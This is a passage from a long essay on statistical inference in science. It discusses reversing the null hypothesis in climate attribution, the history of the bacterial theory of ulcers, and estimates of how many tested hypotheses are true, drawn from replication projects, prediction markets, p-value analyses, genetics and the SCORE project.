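But Trenberth's discussion of rainfall shows that reversing the null doesn't solve the problem. Rainfall varies so much that researchers often can't reject either "no change" or "a 5% increase". Reversing the null changes which hypothesis gets the benefit of the doubt, but the measurements are just as uninformative. Physics does favour an increase, because air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and the air over the oceans already holds about 4% more than in the 1970s. That is a reason for a prior centred above zero for heavy rain, and Trenberth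 compares his proposal to a change of prior. A 2011 blog post by julesandjames, *null hypothesis in climate science*, describes him as "grasping towards a Bayesian approach" without quite getting there.

The climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) wanted to drop the null hypothesis from this kind of research. She called "no human influence" trivially false and said that rejecting it does not support the IPCC's claim that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. She preferred to debate how large the human share is. She also warned that a reversed null might direct money towards attempts to disprove dangerous climate change.

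*In defense of the traditional null hypothesis* (Allen, 2011) called Trenberth's proposal "misguided" and Curry's "worse still". Human influence makes some weather events more likely and others less likely, so Allen thinks it is still worth testing whether that influence raised the risk of a particular flood at all, or more than doubled it. Curry replied that she had not proposed giving up hypothesis tests in general.

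Allen's point about direction is the best reason not to reverse the null everywhere. For global temperature, so much evidence has accumulated that "no human influence" is no longer a reasonable default. Human influence on a single storm may depend on winds and air circulation, where Trenberth accepts that natural variability is much larger than any expected human signal. A reader who uses priors can assign human influence a high probability for a heatwave and a lower one for a change in storm tracks.

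Lloyd and Oreskes (2018), in *Climate Change Attribution*, argue that neither approach is right in any absolute sense, because society may care more about one kind of error in some settings and the other kind in others. They report that most scientists in the field reacted very negatively to proposals for other methods. Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021), in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, add that climate scientists demand more proof than courts do.

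However, a 95% confidence level can't be compared directly with a court's standard of "more likely than not". Naomi Oreskes had compared the 95% rule to refusing a bet with a nearly 95% chance of winning, but *Significance Levels are Made a Whipping Boy on Climate Change Evidence* (Error Statistics, 2015) pointed out that this mistakes the confidence level for the probability that the claim is true. An improbable claim can pass the 95% rule and still fall short of a court's standard. A claim that starts at 80% probability and gets a non-significant result with a Bayes factor of one half is still 67% likely to be true, which would satisfy a court.

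### Stomach ulcers

People often use the history of stomach ulcers against sceptics. Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, proposed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* causes most ulcers, and won the 2005 Nobel Prize for this work. The essay *Publish or perish* uses the story to criticise how science treats new ideas, and gives the usual version: "Nobody believed them."

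The table gives a more detailed chronology, based on *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) for the years up to 1954 and mainly on *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) for later years.

| Date | Evidence | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| 1875–1940 | Microscopes show bacteria in ulcers. Two researchers blame particular species, but others can't repeat their results. | Interest fades |
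| 1943–1953 | Surgery that reduces stomach acid appears to work | Only 4 of 162 papers on the causes of ulcers mention bacteria as a possible cause |
| 1954 | Palmer finds no bacteria in 1,180 people, using a stain unsuited to spiral bacteria | The finding reinforces the belief that stomachs are sterile |
| 1979–1982 | Warren sees spiral bacteria. He and Marshall study 100 patients and grow the bacteria for the first time in April 1982. | In 1983 a conference rejects Marshall's report but accepts 59 of the 67 submitted |
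| 1983–1984 | *The Lancet* publishes their findings. In July 1984 Marshall drinks a culture of the bacteria and develops gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining). | Many specialists consider the idea preposterous |
| 1984–1994 | Trials show that removing the bacteria cures about 90% of duodenal ulcers (those just below the stomach) | A US National Institutes of Health panel recommends antibiotics in 1994 |

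In 1983 there were good reasons for doubt. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, plausibility and Greek tragedy* recounts that drugs that neutralised or reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, though the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment. The 100-patient study found the bacteria in all the patients with duodenal ulcers and, according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, in 80% of those with stomach ulcers. The association was striking, but the study would have found much the same thing if the bacteria merely settled in tissue that was already inflamed, so it could do little to separate the two explanations. Marshall himself had asked in *The Lancet* whether they were "pathogens or merely commensals in a damaged mucosa" (harmless residents of an injured stomach lining).

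Marshall's experiment on himself was better evidence that the bacteria cause gastritis, but he didn't develop an ulcer. The trials could settle the question, since removing harmless bacteria wouldn't cure ulcers. A reader who gave the bacterial theory a 1% probability in 1983 and then saw two independent trials, each with a Bayes factor of 100 in its favour, would end up at 99%. On this reading, doubt fell about as fast as the evidence came in, and official advice changed twelve years after anyone first grew the bacteria. These dates can't rule out an avoidable delay of a few years.

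The Greek doctor John Lykoudis is a harder case for sceptics. According to Science-Based Medicine, he began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958 and eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. In 1967 he asked the Greek health ministry to give his treatment to 50 patients and the standard one to another 50, but the authorities refused. A disciplinary committee fined him in 1968, and he died in 1980.

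His records didn't show how each patient fared, and he never identified the bacteria, so doctors had little reason to believe him. But that was a poor reason to refuse the trial, because ulcers affect up to 10% of people. Even a 2% chance that antibiotics cured them would have justified a test on 100 patients.

### Choosing a prior for a claim of harm

Starting out sceptical is defensible when a claim of harm comes from a wide search. Suppose researchers compare 200 symptoms between people who take a drug and people who don't, and the drug really causes two of them. With a power of 0.8 and an alpha of 0.05, they will get about 10 false alarms and 1.6 true ones on average, so each alarm has about a 14% chance of being real. Scepticism is also reasonable when researchers have already looked for the harm in good studies and not found it. Science-Based Medicine puts the claim that childhood vaccines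 cause autism in this group.

An evidence-based prior is better when there is already a reason to expect harm, for instance because related drugs cause it, the drug acts on the organ in question, or earlier studies suggest it. The prior should be centred on the effect this evidence supports, with allowance for any flaws the earlier studies share. In the antidepressant case, a prior centred on zero would ignore the earlier studies.

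A neutral prior is a useful starting point when there is little evidence either way, or when the people who will use the result face different consequences from errors. Greenland recommends that every Bayesian report also show the results without its prior, so that readers can see how much the prior changed them.

The choice of prior may matter less than it seems. In the Vioxx trial with 10 events against 7, suppose a risk at least a quarter higher than on the older drug would be serious enough to matter. A reader with a very wide, neutral prior would put the probability of this at about 61%, and a sceptic who used the same bell curve as the ivermectin trial would put it at about 31%. If missing the harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 10%, and both probabilities are far above it.

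## How many tested hypotheses are true

The regulators who started at 10% and at 2% could settle their disagreement if they knew how often claims of that kind turn out to be true. Several teams have tried to estimate this base rate for psychology and medicine. Their estimates range from about 4% to about 50%, partly because the teams did not all count the same thing.

### Why the base rate is hard to measure

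Two hypothetical fields each test 1,000 hypotheses with a power of 0.8. In the strict field, 100 hypotheses are true and researchers follow their plans, so 5% of the false ones come out significant. That gives 80 true findings and 45 false ones. In the loose field, 250 hypotheses are true, but flexible analysis raises the false positive rate to 15%. That gives 200 true findings and about 113 false ones. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 64% in both fields.

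If an independent team repeated every significant finding once, with the same power and an honest analysis, it would succeed about 53% of the time in either field, so replication results alone wouldn't distinguish the two. Requiring researchers in the loose field to register their plans and stick to them would raise its PPV to 84%. The same rule wouldn't raise the PPV in the strict field, which needs a stricter significance threshold or better hypotheses.

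A complete list of tests would show which field is which, since 12.5% of all tests are significant in the strict field and 31% in the loose one. Nobody has such a list, because researchers leave many negative results unpublished.

### Estimates from repeated experiments

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 experiments from three leading psychology journals. Only 36% of the repeats gave a significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, Etz and Vandekerckhove (2016) calculated Bayes factors for 72 of the pairs and found that none of the repeats gave strong evidence for the null hypothesis. The nonsignificant repeats therefore do not show that the original findings were false, and estimating the base rate of true hypotheses from these data requires a statistical model.

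The best-known model is by Valen Johnson and colleagues (2017), and Cao, Yi and Habiger (2026) describe it in *Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values*. Johnson's team treated 73 of the original results as the visible part of a larger set of tests. They assumed that every result with a p-value below 0.052 was published, along with only 0.6% of the others. Under their preferred assumption about the size of real effects, they estimated that 7% of the tested hypotheses were true. A different assumption gave 11%.

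The 7% figure corresponds to about 700 tests. About 49 of them tested real effects, and at the estimated power of 0.75, about 37 of those were significant. The other 651 produced about 34 false positives. The total is 71 significant results, close to the 70 in the sample, and nearly half of the 71 are false positives.

But one idea can give rise to several of these 700 tests. Suppose researchers tested 140 ideas in five ways each, and every real effect belonged to a different idea. Then 35% of the ideas were right, even though only 7% of the tests were of real effects. It is therefore hard to tell from the model whether a field has few good ideas or tries many analyses of each one.

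Ingre and Nilsonne (2018), in *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*, instead looked for every combination of base rate and power that fits the 36%. A repeat succeeds with probability

PPV × power + (1 − PPV) × 0.025

where 0.025 is the chance that a false finding comes out significant again in the right direction. The PPV itself depends on the base rate and the power of the original study. This leaves one equation with two unknowns, so a lower base rate can always be traded for higher power. Ingre and Nilsonne allowed power to vary between studies and gave the repeats 6 to 10 percentage points more power than the originals. On those terms, a base rate of 5% requires an average power of about 74% in the original studies, and a base rate below about 2.7% would require a power above 100%.

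Researchers have considered 5% to 20% a plausible range for the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. A base rate of 5% implies that average power was 75% and that 41% of the significant findings were true, while a base rate of 20% implies 48% and 62%. The lower end is fairly secure, because few people believe that psychology experiments had an average power much above 75%. The upper end depends on how low average power could have been. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites a survey of more than 12,000 effect sizes in psychology, in which the median power was about 36% and only 8% of studies had a power of about 80%. A few very powerful studies can raise the average well above the median, so a median of 36% doesn't rule out an average of 48%. Still, if average power was only a little below 48%, the base rate could be well above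 20%.

Wilson and Wixted applied their count of sign reversals to the same project in *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect* (2018), and found lower prior odds in social psychology than in cognitive psychology. They suggested that this might explain why fewer social psychology findings replicated, and that social psychologists may place more value on risky ideas. They did not think either approach was better for advancing knowledge.

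Their count implied that about half of the social psychology effects were null. Nearly all the original experiments had been significant, so this is best read as half of significant findings. If true and false findings are equally common, with a significance threshold of 0.05 and power of 0.8, the prior odds that a tested hypothesis is true must be 0.05 to 0.8, or 1 to 16, which is a base rate of about 6%.

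*Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates* objects that noisy studies of small real effects also reverse direction. This objection applies to the comparison between fields as well as to the figure. If social psychologists study smaller effects with similar numbers of people, their experiments have less power, so they would see more reversals and fewer successful repeats even if their ideas were right just as often.

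### Asking researchers to bet

We can also estimate how plausible a hypothesis was by asking people who know the field. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, did this for 44 of the studies before the replication results were in. They gave each participating researcher $100 to trade contracts that paid $1 if a given study replicated and nothing if it didn't. A price of 55 cents suggests that the participants put the chance of replication at about 55%.

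The market correctly predicted the outcomes of 71% of the 41 completed replications, counting a price above 50% as a prediction of success. A simple average of the participants' own forecasts, collected before trading began, was right for 58%.

Dreber and colleagues then worked backwards from the price to the prior, the probability that the finding was true before the original study. Suppose a contract costs 55 cents, which implies a 55% chance that the repeat succeeds. If the repeat has a power of 0.9, it succeeds 90% of the time when the finding is true and 2.5% of the time, by luck, when it is false. The finding then has a 60% chance of being true, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the original study had a power of 0.8, its significant result multiplied the odds by 16, so they started at about 0.094 to 1, a prior of 8.6%.

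Dreber and colleagues calculated a median prior probability of 8.8% that a hypothesis was true, with a range from 0.7% to 66%. The median rose to 56% after the original study. It was 98% after a successful repeat and 6% after a failed one.

This method depends heavily on the power of the original studies and how honestly they were reported. If their power was 0.36, a significant result multiplied the odds by only about 7, and the same contract implies a prior of 17%. If power was 0.8 but researchers turned 10% of their negative results into positive ones, it implies about 21%. However, the prices were too high on average, and correcting for this lowers the prior. The average price was 55%, but only 39% of the repeats succeeded, and using 39% instead of 55% gives a prior of about 4%.

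Dreber and colleagues add that top psychology journals may prefer positive findings on unlikely hypotheses. If so, the median prior would be too low for psychology as a whole, although it would suit a reader of those journals. In a 2015 blog post with the same title as their paper, Andrew Gelman liked the idea but was unhappy about calling hypotheses "true" or "false". His objection applies to every estimate of how many hypotheses are true, as does the objection that effects are rarely exactly zero.

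### Estimates from published p-values

Published papers contain far more p-values than anyone could check by repeating the experiments, but the distribution of those p-values can indicate how many findings are false. P-values from false findings should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, while those from true findings tend to be closer to 0. Many p-values just below 0.05 therefore suggest many false findings.

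In 2014, Jager and Leek applied this idea to more than 5,000 significant p-values from the abstracts of leading medical journals. They estimated that 14% of the findings were false. This percentage is called the *false discovery rate*, and it equals 100% minus the PPV. With a power of 0.8, a false discovery rate of 14% would mean a base rate of about 28%.

Several statisticians, including Ioannidis and Goodman, objected to Jager and Leek's estimate. Cao and colleagues summarise one shared complaint, that Jager and Leek did not allow for authors choosing which results to put in an abstract. Benjamini and Hechtlinger found that including p-values reported as exactly 0.05 raised the estimated false discovery rate from 14% to 20%.

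Cao and colleagues use a simpler method to show where such figures come from. About 8% of the significant p-values from *The Lancet* lie between 0.035 and 0.05. That interval makes up 30% of the range from 0 to 0.05, so 30% of the p-values from false findings should fall there. If all the p-values in the interval came from false findings, false findings would make up 8/30, or about 26%, of the significant results. A few come from true findings, and allowing for these, with a power of 0.8, lowers the estimate to 19%, the same figure that Jager and Leek had for the journal.

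These estimates assume that every p-value below 0.05 is equally likely to appear in an abstract. If p-values below 0.025 are instead 2.5 times as likely to appear as those between 0.025 and 0.05, many false findings with p-values near 0.05 are missing from abstracts, and Cao and colleagues' estimate rises from 19% to 30%.

Even this understates the problem, because they keep the share of true null hypotheses fixed at 80% when correcting for the missing values. Solving their equations again with that share free to fit the data gives a false discovery rate of about 42% and lowers the base rate from 21% to 6%. Both solutions use the same p-values and differ only in a guess about how authors and editors treat a p-value of 0.04, which hardly anyone can observe.

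A newer method, the *z-curve*, fits a mixture of curves to the test results and estimates what share of all tests, published or not, came out significant. In 2023, Schimmack and Bartoš applied it to clinical trials in the same medical journals. Cao and colleagues report a false discovery rate of about 14% for their study too.

The z-curve figure is an upper limit, based on a formula that Sorić proposed in 1989:

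largest false discovery rate = (1 / discovery rate − 1) × alpha / (1 − alpha)

The discovery rate is the share of all tests that are significant. If at most 14% of significant results are false positives, the discovery rate is about 27%. For a given discovery rate, false positives are most common when every real effect is detected, in which case 23% of the hypotheses would be true. But the same rate could also mean that every hypothesis was true and the average power was only 27%. The z-curve can therefore be evidence that most significant results in these journals are not false positives, while leaving the share of true hypotheses anywhere between 23% and 100%. It also relies on assumptions about which significant results get published.

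Some published estimates of the share of false discoveries depend on an assumed base rate of true hypotheses. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, collected 487,996 test results from 35,515 psychology papers and estimated that 17.7% of discoveries were false, assuming that half of all tested hypotheses are true. That figure follows from the PPV formula with an average power of about 0.23, which Cao and colleagues quote from the same study. If one hypothesis in ten were true, the same data would give 66%.

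### When researchers can't hide negative results

Researchers can estimate the share of tested hypotheses that are true more directly when every result is published. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews a study's plan before anyone has collected the data and promises at that stage to publish the study whatever the result. Researchers then have little reason to search for a significant result or leave a negative one unpublished.

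In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Ordinary papers could hardly reach a 96% rate of positive results without selection. Ingre and Nilsonne calculate that even a 90% rate would require either that every hypothesis is true and every study has 90% power, or that about 90% of hypotheses are true and every study has 100% power.

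The 44% can be turned into a base rate. Let *b* be the share of true hypotheses, and suppose that registered reports have a power of 0.9 and an alpha of 0.05. Then

0.44 = 0.9 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b)

which gives *b* = 0.39/0.85, or about 46%.

Lower power would mean an even higher base rate, because more of the negative results would be missed effects. The base rate would be 71% with a power of 0.6, and even with perfect power it would be 41%, several times the 7% from Johnson's model. However, the mix of hypotheses isn't typical. Many of the registered reports were replications, and people often repeat a study because they doubt it. *Psychology, replication & beyond* describes an early collection in which 10 of 13 registered replications of prominent social psychology findings failed. But researchers who commit months of work to a large study may choose ideas they already have reason to believe.

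The two figures may also differ because Scheel and colleagues counted one hypothesis per paper, while Johnson's model counts every analysis that might have been published. The base rate could be 46% among main hypotheses and much lower among all the comparisons researchers run on their data.

The large heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed, which Autzen cites against Bird, suggest a much lower base rate. Of the 25 trials that researchers registered in advance, two (8%) succeeded. With a power of 0.9 and an alpha of 0.05, that success rate implies that about 4% of the treatments worked. Because the sample is small, the base rate could be as high as about 25%. The estimate is also specific to large trials funded by a public institute, in a field that already had effective drugs to compare against.

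For trials of all kinds, *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* argues for a base rate of about 50%. Doctors should not assign patients to a treatment they know to be inferior, so an ethical trial starts from uncertainty about which treatment is better (*equipoise*). The paper cites an analysis by Djulbegovic and colleagues, who found that new treatments beat standard ones in about 50–60% of trials. But if "beat" only means that the estimate favoured the new treatment, chance alone would produce about 50% even if every new treatment were no better or worse than the old one. The paper also reports that a large American cancer research group found a positive result in about 30% of its trials. By the same calculation as for the heart trials, that would mean a base rate of about 29%.

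### Rare truths or biased reports

Bird thinks that when few tested hypotheses are true, many replications will fail even if nobody did anything wrong. Autzen replies that disputes about the proportion of true hypotheses are notoriously hard to settle, whereas there is direct evidence of bias. Researchers have found many published trials whose investigators added, dropped or changed a main outcome during the analysis. Autzen also argues that Bird's account gives no reason for registering studies in advance.

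The table shows three explanations for the 36% replication rate in psychology. The first row uses the figures from Johnson's model. The second combines the base rate implied by the registered reports with the median power from the survey of effect sizes. The third is an invented mixture in which researchers turn 10% of their negative results into positive ones. In each row, the replication has the same power as the original study.

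| Main problem | Base rate | Power | Negative results made positive | Significant findings that are true | Repeats that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few hypotheses are true | 7% | 0.75 | 0% | 53% | 41% |
| Studies are too small | 46% | 0.36 | 0% | 86% | 31% |
| Some bias, moderate power | 25% | 0.60 | 10% | 60% | 37% |

Ingre and Nilsonne give a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 46% for the observed rate, so the data are compatible with all three rows. Bird is right that a low base rate could explain the failures, but so could low power. Yet 86% of significant findings would be true under the second row's assumptions, and only 53% under the first row's.

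The heart trials, Autzen's best evidence for bias, also support Bird. If 4% of the treatments worked both before and after compulsory registration began in 2000, the earlier researchers must have turned more than half of their negative results into positive ones to reach a success rate of 57%, unless many negative trials went unpublished. This would be five times the bias Ioannidis assumed for a good randomised trial. But once registration had removed most of the bias, very few treatments seemed to work. In this field it looks as though hypotheses were rarely true, reports were biased, and each problem made the other worse.

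The case that very few tested hypotheses are true is weaker in psychology. The estimates near 10% come from models that assume fairly high statistical power or little flexibility in the analysis, and results from registered reports suggest that a good share of main hypotheses are true. A prior of 10% is reasonable for a striking result in a top journal, given the prices traders paid in Dreber and colleagues' prediction markets, but it is too low for an ordinary hypothesis that has support from earlier work and is tested in a carefully planned study.

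The base rate matters more when convincing results become easier to produce. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that generative AI makes them easier to produce, because it can generate polished text, images and analyses with almost no effort, whether or not there is anything behind them. In their example, a genuine result looks convincing 90% of the time and an empty one only 2% of the time, which gives a Bayes factor of 45. If someone generates 20 versions and shows the best, an empty result looks convincing 33% of the time and the Bayes factor drops to 2.7. A claim with a 10% prior would then rise to 23% instead of 83%. As the number of versions grows, the Bayes factor approaches 1, and the share of published claims that are true approaches the base rate. These numbers are illustrative, and picking the best of many attempts is an old problem that AI makes easier to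 fall into. They propose running the whole procedure on cases where the effect is known to be absent and counting how often the output still looks convincing.

### What happened in genetics

Genetics is a rare case in which scientists later found out roughly how many hypotheses had been true. Early researchers usually tested a few genes that seemed relevant to a disease and accepted links with p-values below 0.05. Few of the links lasted, with only 6 out of 166 replicated consistently. Besides chance and selective publication, Moonesinghe and colleagues blame mixed ancestry. If one ancestry is more common among a study's patients than among its healthy volunteers, any gene variant common in that ancestry will seem linked to the disease.

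In 2005, Ioannidis imagined a study that tests 100,000 genetic variants for a link with schizophrenia. Based on how strongly the disease was known to run in families, he guessed that about ten variants would have a real effect, each multiplying the odds of the disease by around 1.3. With a power of 60% and an alpha of 0.05, the study would find six of the ten real variants along with about 5,000 false ones. A significant result would raise the probability that a variant matters from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If bias turned 10% of negative results into positive ones, the probability would rise to only 4.4 in 10,000.

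Geneticists responded by making the threshold much stricter. The human genome has roughly a million independent common variants, so they divided 0.05 by a million to get a threshold of 0.00000005. At that threshold, a scan of the whole genome has only about a 5% chance of producing any false positives.

The stricter threshold would not have been enough without bigger studies. In a study of the size Ioannidis imagined, it would have cut the power to detect his ten variants from 60% to less than 0.1%. Keeping the power at 60% takes nearly seven times as many people, and with that many, more than 99% of significant findings would be true. Research groups therefore pooled their samples and checked new links in separate sets of patients.

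Ioannidis's guess that ten variants were linked to schizophrenia was too low by a factor of at least 28. In 2014 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium reported 108 regions of the genome linked to the disease, based on about 37,000 patients. By 2022 it had found 287 regions, based on about 77,000 patients. These regions account for only a small part of the inherited risk, so thousands of variants probably contribute.

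Ioannidis also overestimated the effects. A typical variant multiplies the odds of schizophrenia by 1.1 or less, not the 1.3 he assumed. Detecting a variant that multiplies the odds by 1.05 takes about 29 times as many people as detecting an equally common one that multiplies them by 1.3. Ioannidis had warned that if most true genetic effects were smaller than 1.05, genetic epidemiology would be "largely utopian". Many of the effects were close to that size, but geneticists could find them once they had studied enough people.

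Even with the better numbers, the old findings are unlikely to be true. Suppose that 300 of the 100,000 variants have a real effect and that each multiplies the odds by 1.06. Because these effects are so small, a study of the size Ioannidis imagined would have a power of only about 8%. The chance that a variant with a p-value below 0.05 has a real effect would be about 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 800 under his original guess.

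## What replications show, and whether surprise predicts failure

Geneticists learned how unreliable their early findings were by repeating the work on many more people, and social scientists have begun to do the same for published claims. The largest project so far, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), began in 2019 with money from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and published its main results in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers repeated studies from several fields, and separate teams used people and computer programs to predict which claims would replicate. Those predictions help to test whether odd-sounding findings fail more often.

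### Half of the claims replicated

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, started with 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They retested 274 claims from 164 of these papers. In each case, the original researchers had reported an effect. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original study reported.

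Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) gave a significant result with the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and if each paper counts once, the rate is 49.3%. No significant effect appeared for 98 claims, and 24 showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. If all the original effects were exactly zero, chance would produce only about 7 reversals, so some of the 24 probably reflect a real difference between the two studies, such as a different population. There are also more reversals than one would expect if, as van Zwet and colleagues estimate, nearly all significant findings have the right direction.

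The replication found a smaller effect than the original in 80% of the papers. The median correlation (r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) fell from 0.25 to 0.10. In an experiment with two equal groups, these correlations correspond to differences of about 0.5 and 0.2 standard deviations. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the teams repeated only positive results.

Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but there were only 13 education papers, and chance could easily explain the differences between fields. The sample also favours studies that were cheap enough to repeat. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Tyner and colleagues point out that costly studies could plausibly be more, less or about equally replicable.

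Deciding what counts as repeating a study takes judgement. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus matter to the claim, and researchers can get that wrong.

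SCORE's best-known forerunner is the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), in which 35 of 97 positive results replicated (36%). About 89 should have replicated if all the original results had been true and accurately measured. The average correlation fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications. Half of the cognitive psychology findings replicated, compared with a quarter of those in social psychology.

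In SCORE, 49% of the psychology papers replicated. Chance could explain the increase from 36% because both samples are small, and they also cover different journals and years. Villaseñor and Nax compared 31 replication projects in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (2026) and found no overall trend towards better replication over time.

### Different verdicts on the same pair of studies

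Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success to their results, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the measure. To see how the measures can disagree, suppose an original study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 545 people finds 0.10. These are SCORE's median figures. The 95% confidence interval is 0.12 to 0.37 for the original and 0.02 to 0.18 for the replication. The table shows the results of five of the measures for this invented pair.

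| Measure | The replication succeeds if | SCORE papers that succeed | Invented pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled result | the two studies combined give a significant effect | 74.8% | Succeeds |
| Prediction interval | its estimate is no further from the original than sampling error in both studies would allow | 51.2% | Just succeeds |
| Significance | it is significant with the same pattern as the original | 49.3% | Succeeds |
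| Original's confidence interval | its estimate falls inside the original's interval | 38.6% | Fails |
| Replication's confidence interval | the original estimate falls inside the replication's interval | 28.6% | Fails |

Pooling gives the highest rate because it counts the original result again, and that result was selected for being positive. The confidence interval measures give low rates because they count a real but smaller effect as a failure. The significance row is therefore more useful for judging whether an effect exists, and the last two rows are more useful for judging whether it is as large as the paper reported.

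In a blog post about SCORE's measures, Lakens and his co-authors (2026) argue that a replication should revisit the original study's question with new data, not ask a new statistical one. On this view, if the original researchers tested whether an effect exists, the replication should be judged on the same test. This gives a clear answer, but a large enough replication can count as a success even if the effect has shrunk to a tenth of its original size.

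### Why the replication rate is not the share of true findings

A replication rate of 36% does not prove that 64% of findings are false, because a replication can miss a real effect. Researchers usually plan for the published effect, which tends to be too large, so the risk of a miss is higher than the planned power suggests. A study of 545 people would almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.25 but would have only about a 65% chance of detecting one of 0.10.

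This affects how to interpret SCORE's 49.3% replication rate. About 48% of the original findings would be true if the replications detected every real effect, 60% if they detected 80% of real effects, and 75% if they detected 65%. These figures allow for the 2.5% of false findings that would replicate by luck. As long as the replications were sound, the share of true findings is therefore at least about as high as the replication rate, and it may be much higher.

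*On the Importance of Modeling the Invisible World of Underlying Effect Sizes* (Wilson and Wixted, 2023) presents a simple model in which half of the tested hypotheses are true, each real effect is half a standard deviation, and the original studies have 50% power. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, researchers find 250 of the 500 real effects and get 25 false positives from the other 500. So 250 of the 275 significant findings are true, a positive predictive value of 91%.

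Another team then repeats all 275 studies. The significant estimates average 0.79 standard deviations, but the true effect is 0.5. The second team plans for 92% power to detect an effect of 0.79, which gives only about 58% power to detect the true one. About 158 of the 275 findings therefore replicate, even though nobody did anything wrong.

That is still well above the 36% in the 2015 project. Wilson and Wixted then suppose the original materials happened to suit the effect slightly better, so that the effect was 0.6 in the first study and 0.5 in the second. The predicted rate falls to 45%, and the average effect falls by half, as it did in the 2015 project. They suggest questionable research practices or imperfect replications may account for the remaining gap.

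The model is a good reason not to treat the replication rate as the PPV, but it isn't good evidence that 91% of findings are true. Wilson and Wixted assumed a base rate of 50% because it seemed most neutral, and a base rate of 7% with high power fits the 36% replication rate about as well.

The direction of the failed replications offers a partial check. If every finding had been false, about half would point the same way as the original, while the model predicts 85%. The actual figure was 73%. A failed replication of a real effect of this size still points the same way as the original about 95% of the time, so 73% suggests that roughly half of the failures involved real effects. Adding the 35 successes would make about two-thirds of the original findings true. As with the earlier counts of sign reversals, this estimate would rise if the real effects were smaller.

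In a reanalysis of SCORE published in September, López-Nicolás (2026) doubts that one original study and one replication can usually settle whether a finding replicated. In simulations based on SCORE's data, none of the methods could do this reliably at typical sample sizes. For example, if the replication with 545 people had found a correlation of 0.05, its confidence interval would run from −0.03 to 0.13, which is compatible with no effect and with an effect at the bottom of the original study's range.

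The reanalysis then combines each pair of studies with methods that correct for possible bias in the original. The combined estimates are much closer to the replication's than to the original's, and the methods reject the null hypothesis in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs. Those rates are higher than the 49.3% that replicated by the usual standard but lower than the 91% from Wilson and Wixted's model. They don't directly estimate the PPV, because the methods can miss small real effects and both studies in a pair may share a flaw. Still, they are hard to reconcile with most of these findings being false positives. A typical finding in SCORE looks more like a real effect that the original paper exaggerated.

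### Is 55% low?

Tyner and colleagues describe earlier replication rates as low, but they write that "the optimal replicability rate is not known". Rubin, in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* (2026), argues that without a target, nobody can say that a rate is too low. As with the PPV, researchers could raise the rate by testing only hypotheses that are already likely to be true, so a good rate may be lower for early exploration than for research that will guide medical treatment or public policy.

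Rubin suggests comparing the observed rate with what researchers expect. Across six forecasting studies, people expected about 63% of replications to succeed, and about 50% did. Rubin doubts that this gap of 13 percentage points amounts to a crisis and suggests that people should expect a rate near 50%. Expectations may already be moving that way. Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* reports a survey in which psychology experts predicted that 55% of recent studies in top journals would replicate.

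Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, thinks the replication rate matters less than scientists' surprise at it. Tyner and colleagues likewise write that the problem to solve is overconfidence. Rubin largely agrees with them, and the dispute is mainly about whether to change research practices or expectations. The inflated effect sizes are harder to excuse, because a reader who correctly expected half of SCORE's findings to replicate would still have overestimated most effects by trusting the published figures.

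Another objection, which Rubin's *Critical Metascience Roundup* attributes to Berna Devezer and Erkan Buzbas, is that an average replication rate across very different kinds of research has no stable meaning. This is the reference class problem again, since a 55% average may combine claims that almost always replicate with claims that almost never do. The average is a reasonable place for a reader to start, but it is more useful if there is some way to tell which claims are likely to fail.

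### Do surprising findings fail more often?

The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 psychology project provides the most direct test of whether surprise predicts failure. The project collected ratings of how surprising each original effect was, and more surprising effects replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.24 between surprise and replication success. A correlation of that size would correspond to replication rates of roughly 45% for the less surprising half of the studies and 27% for the more surprising half.

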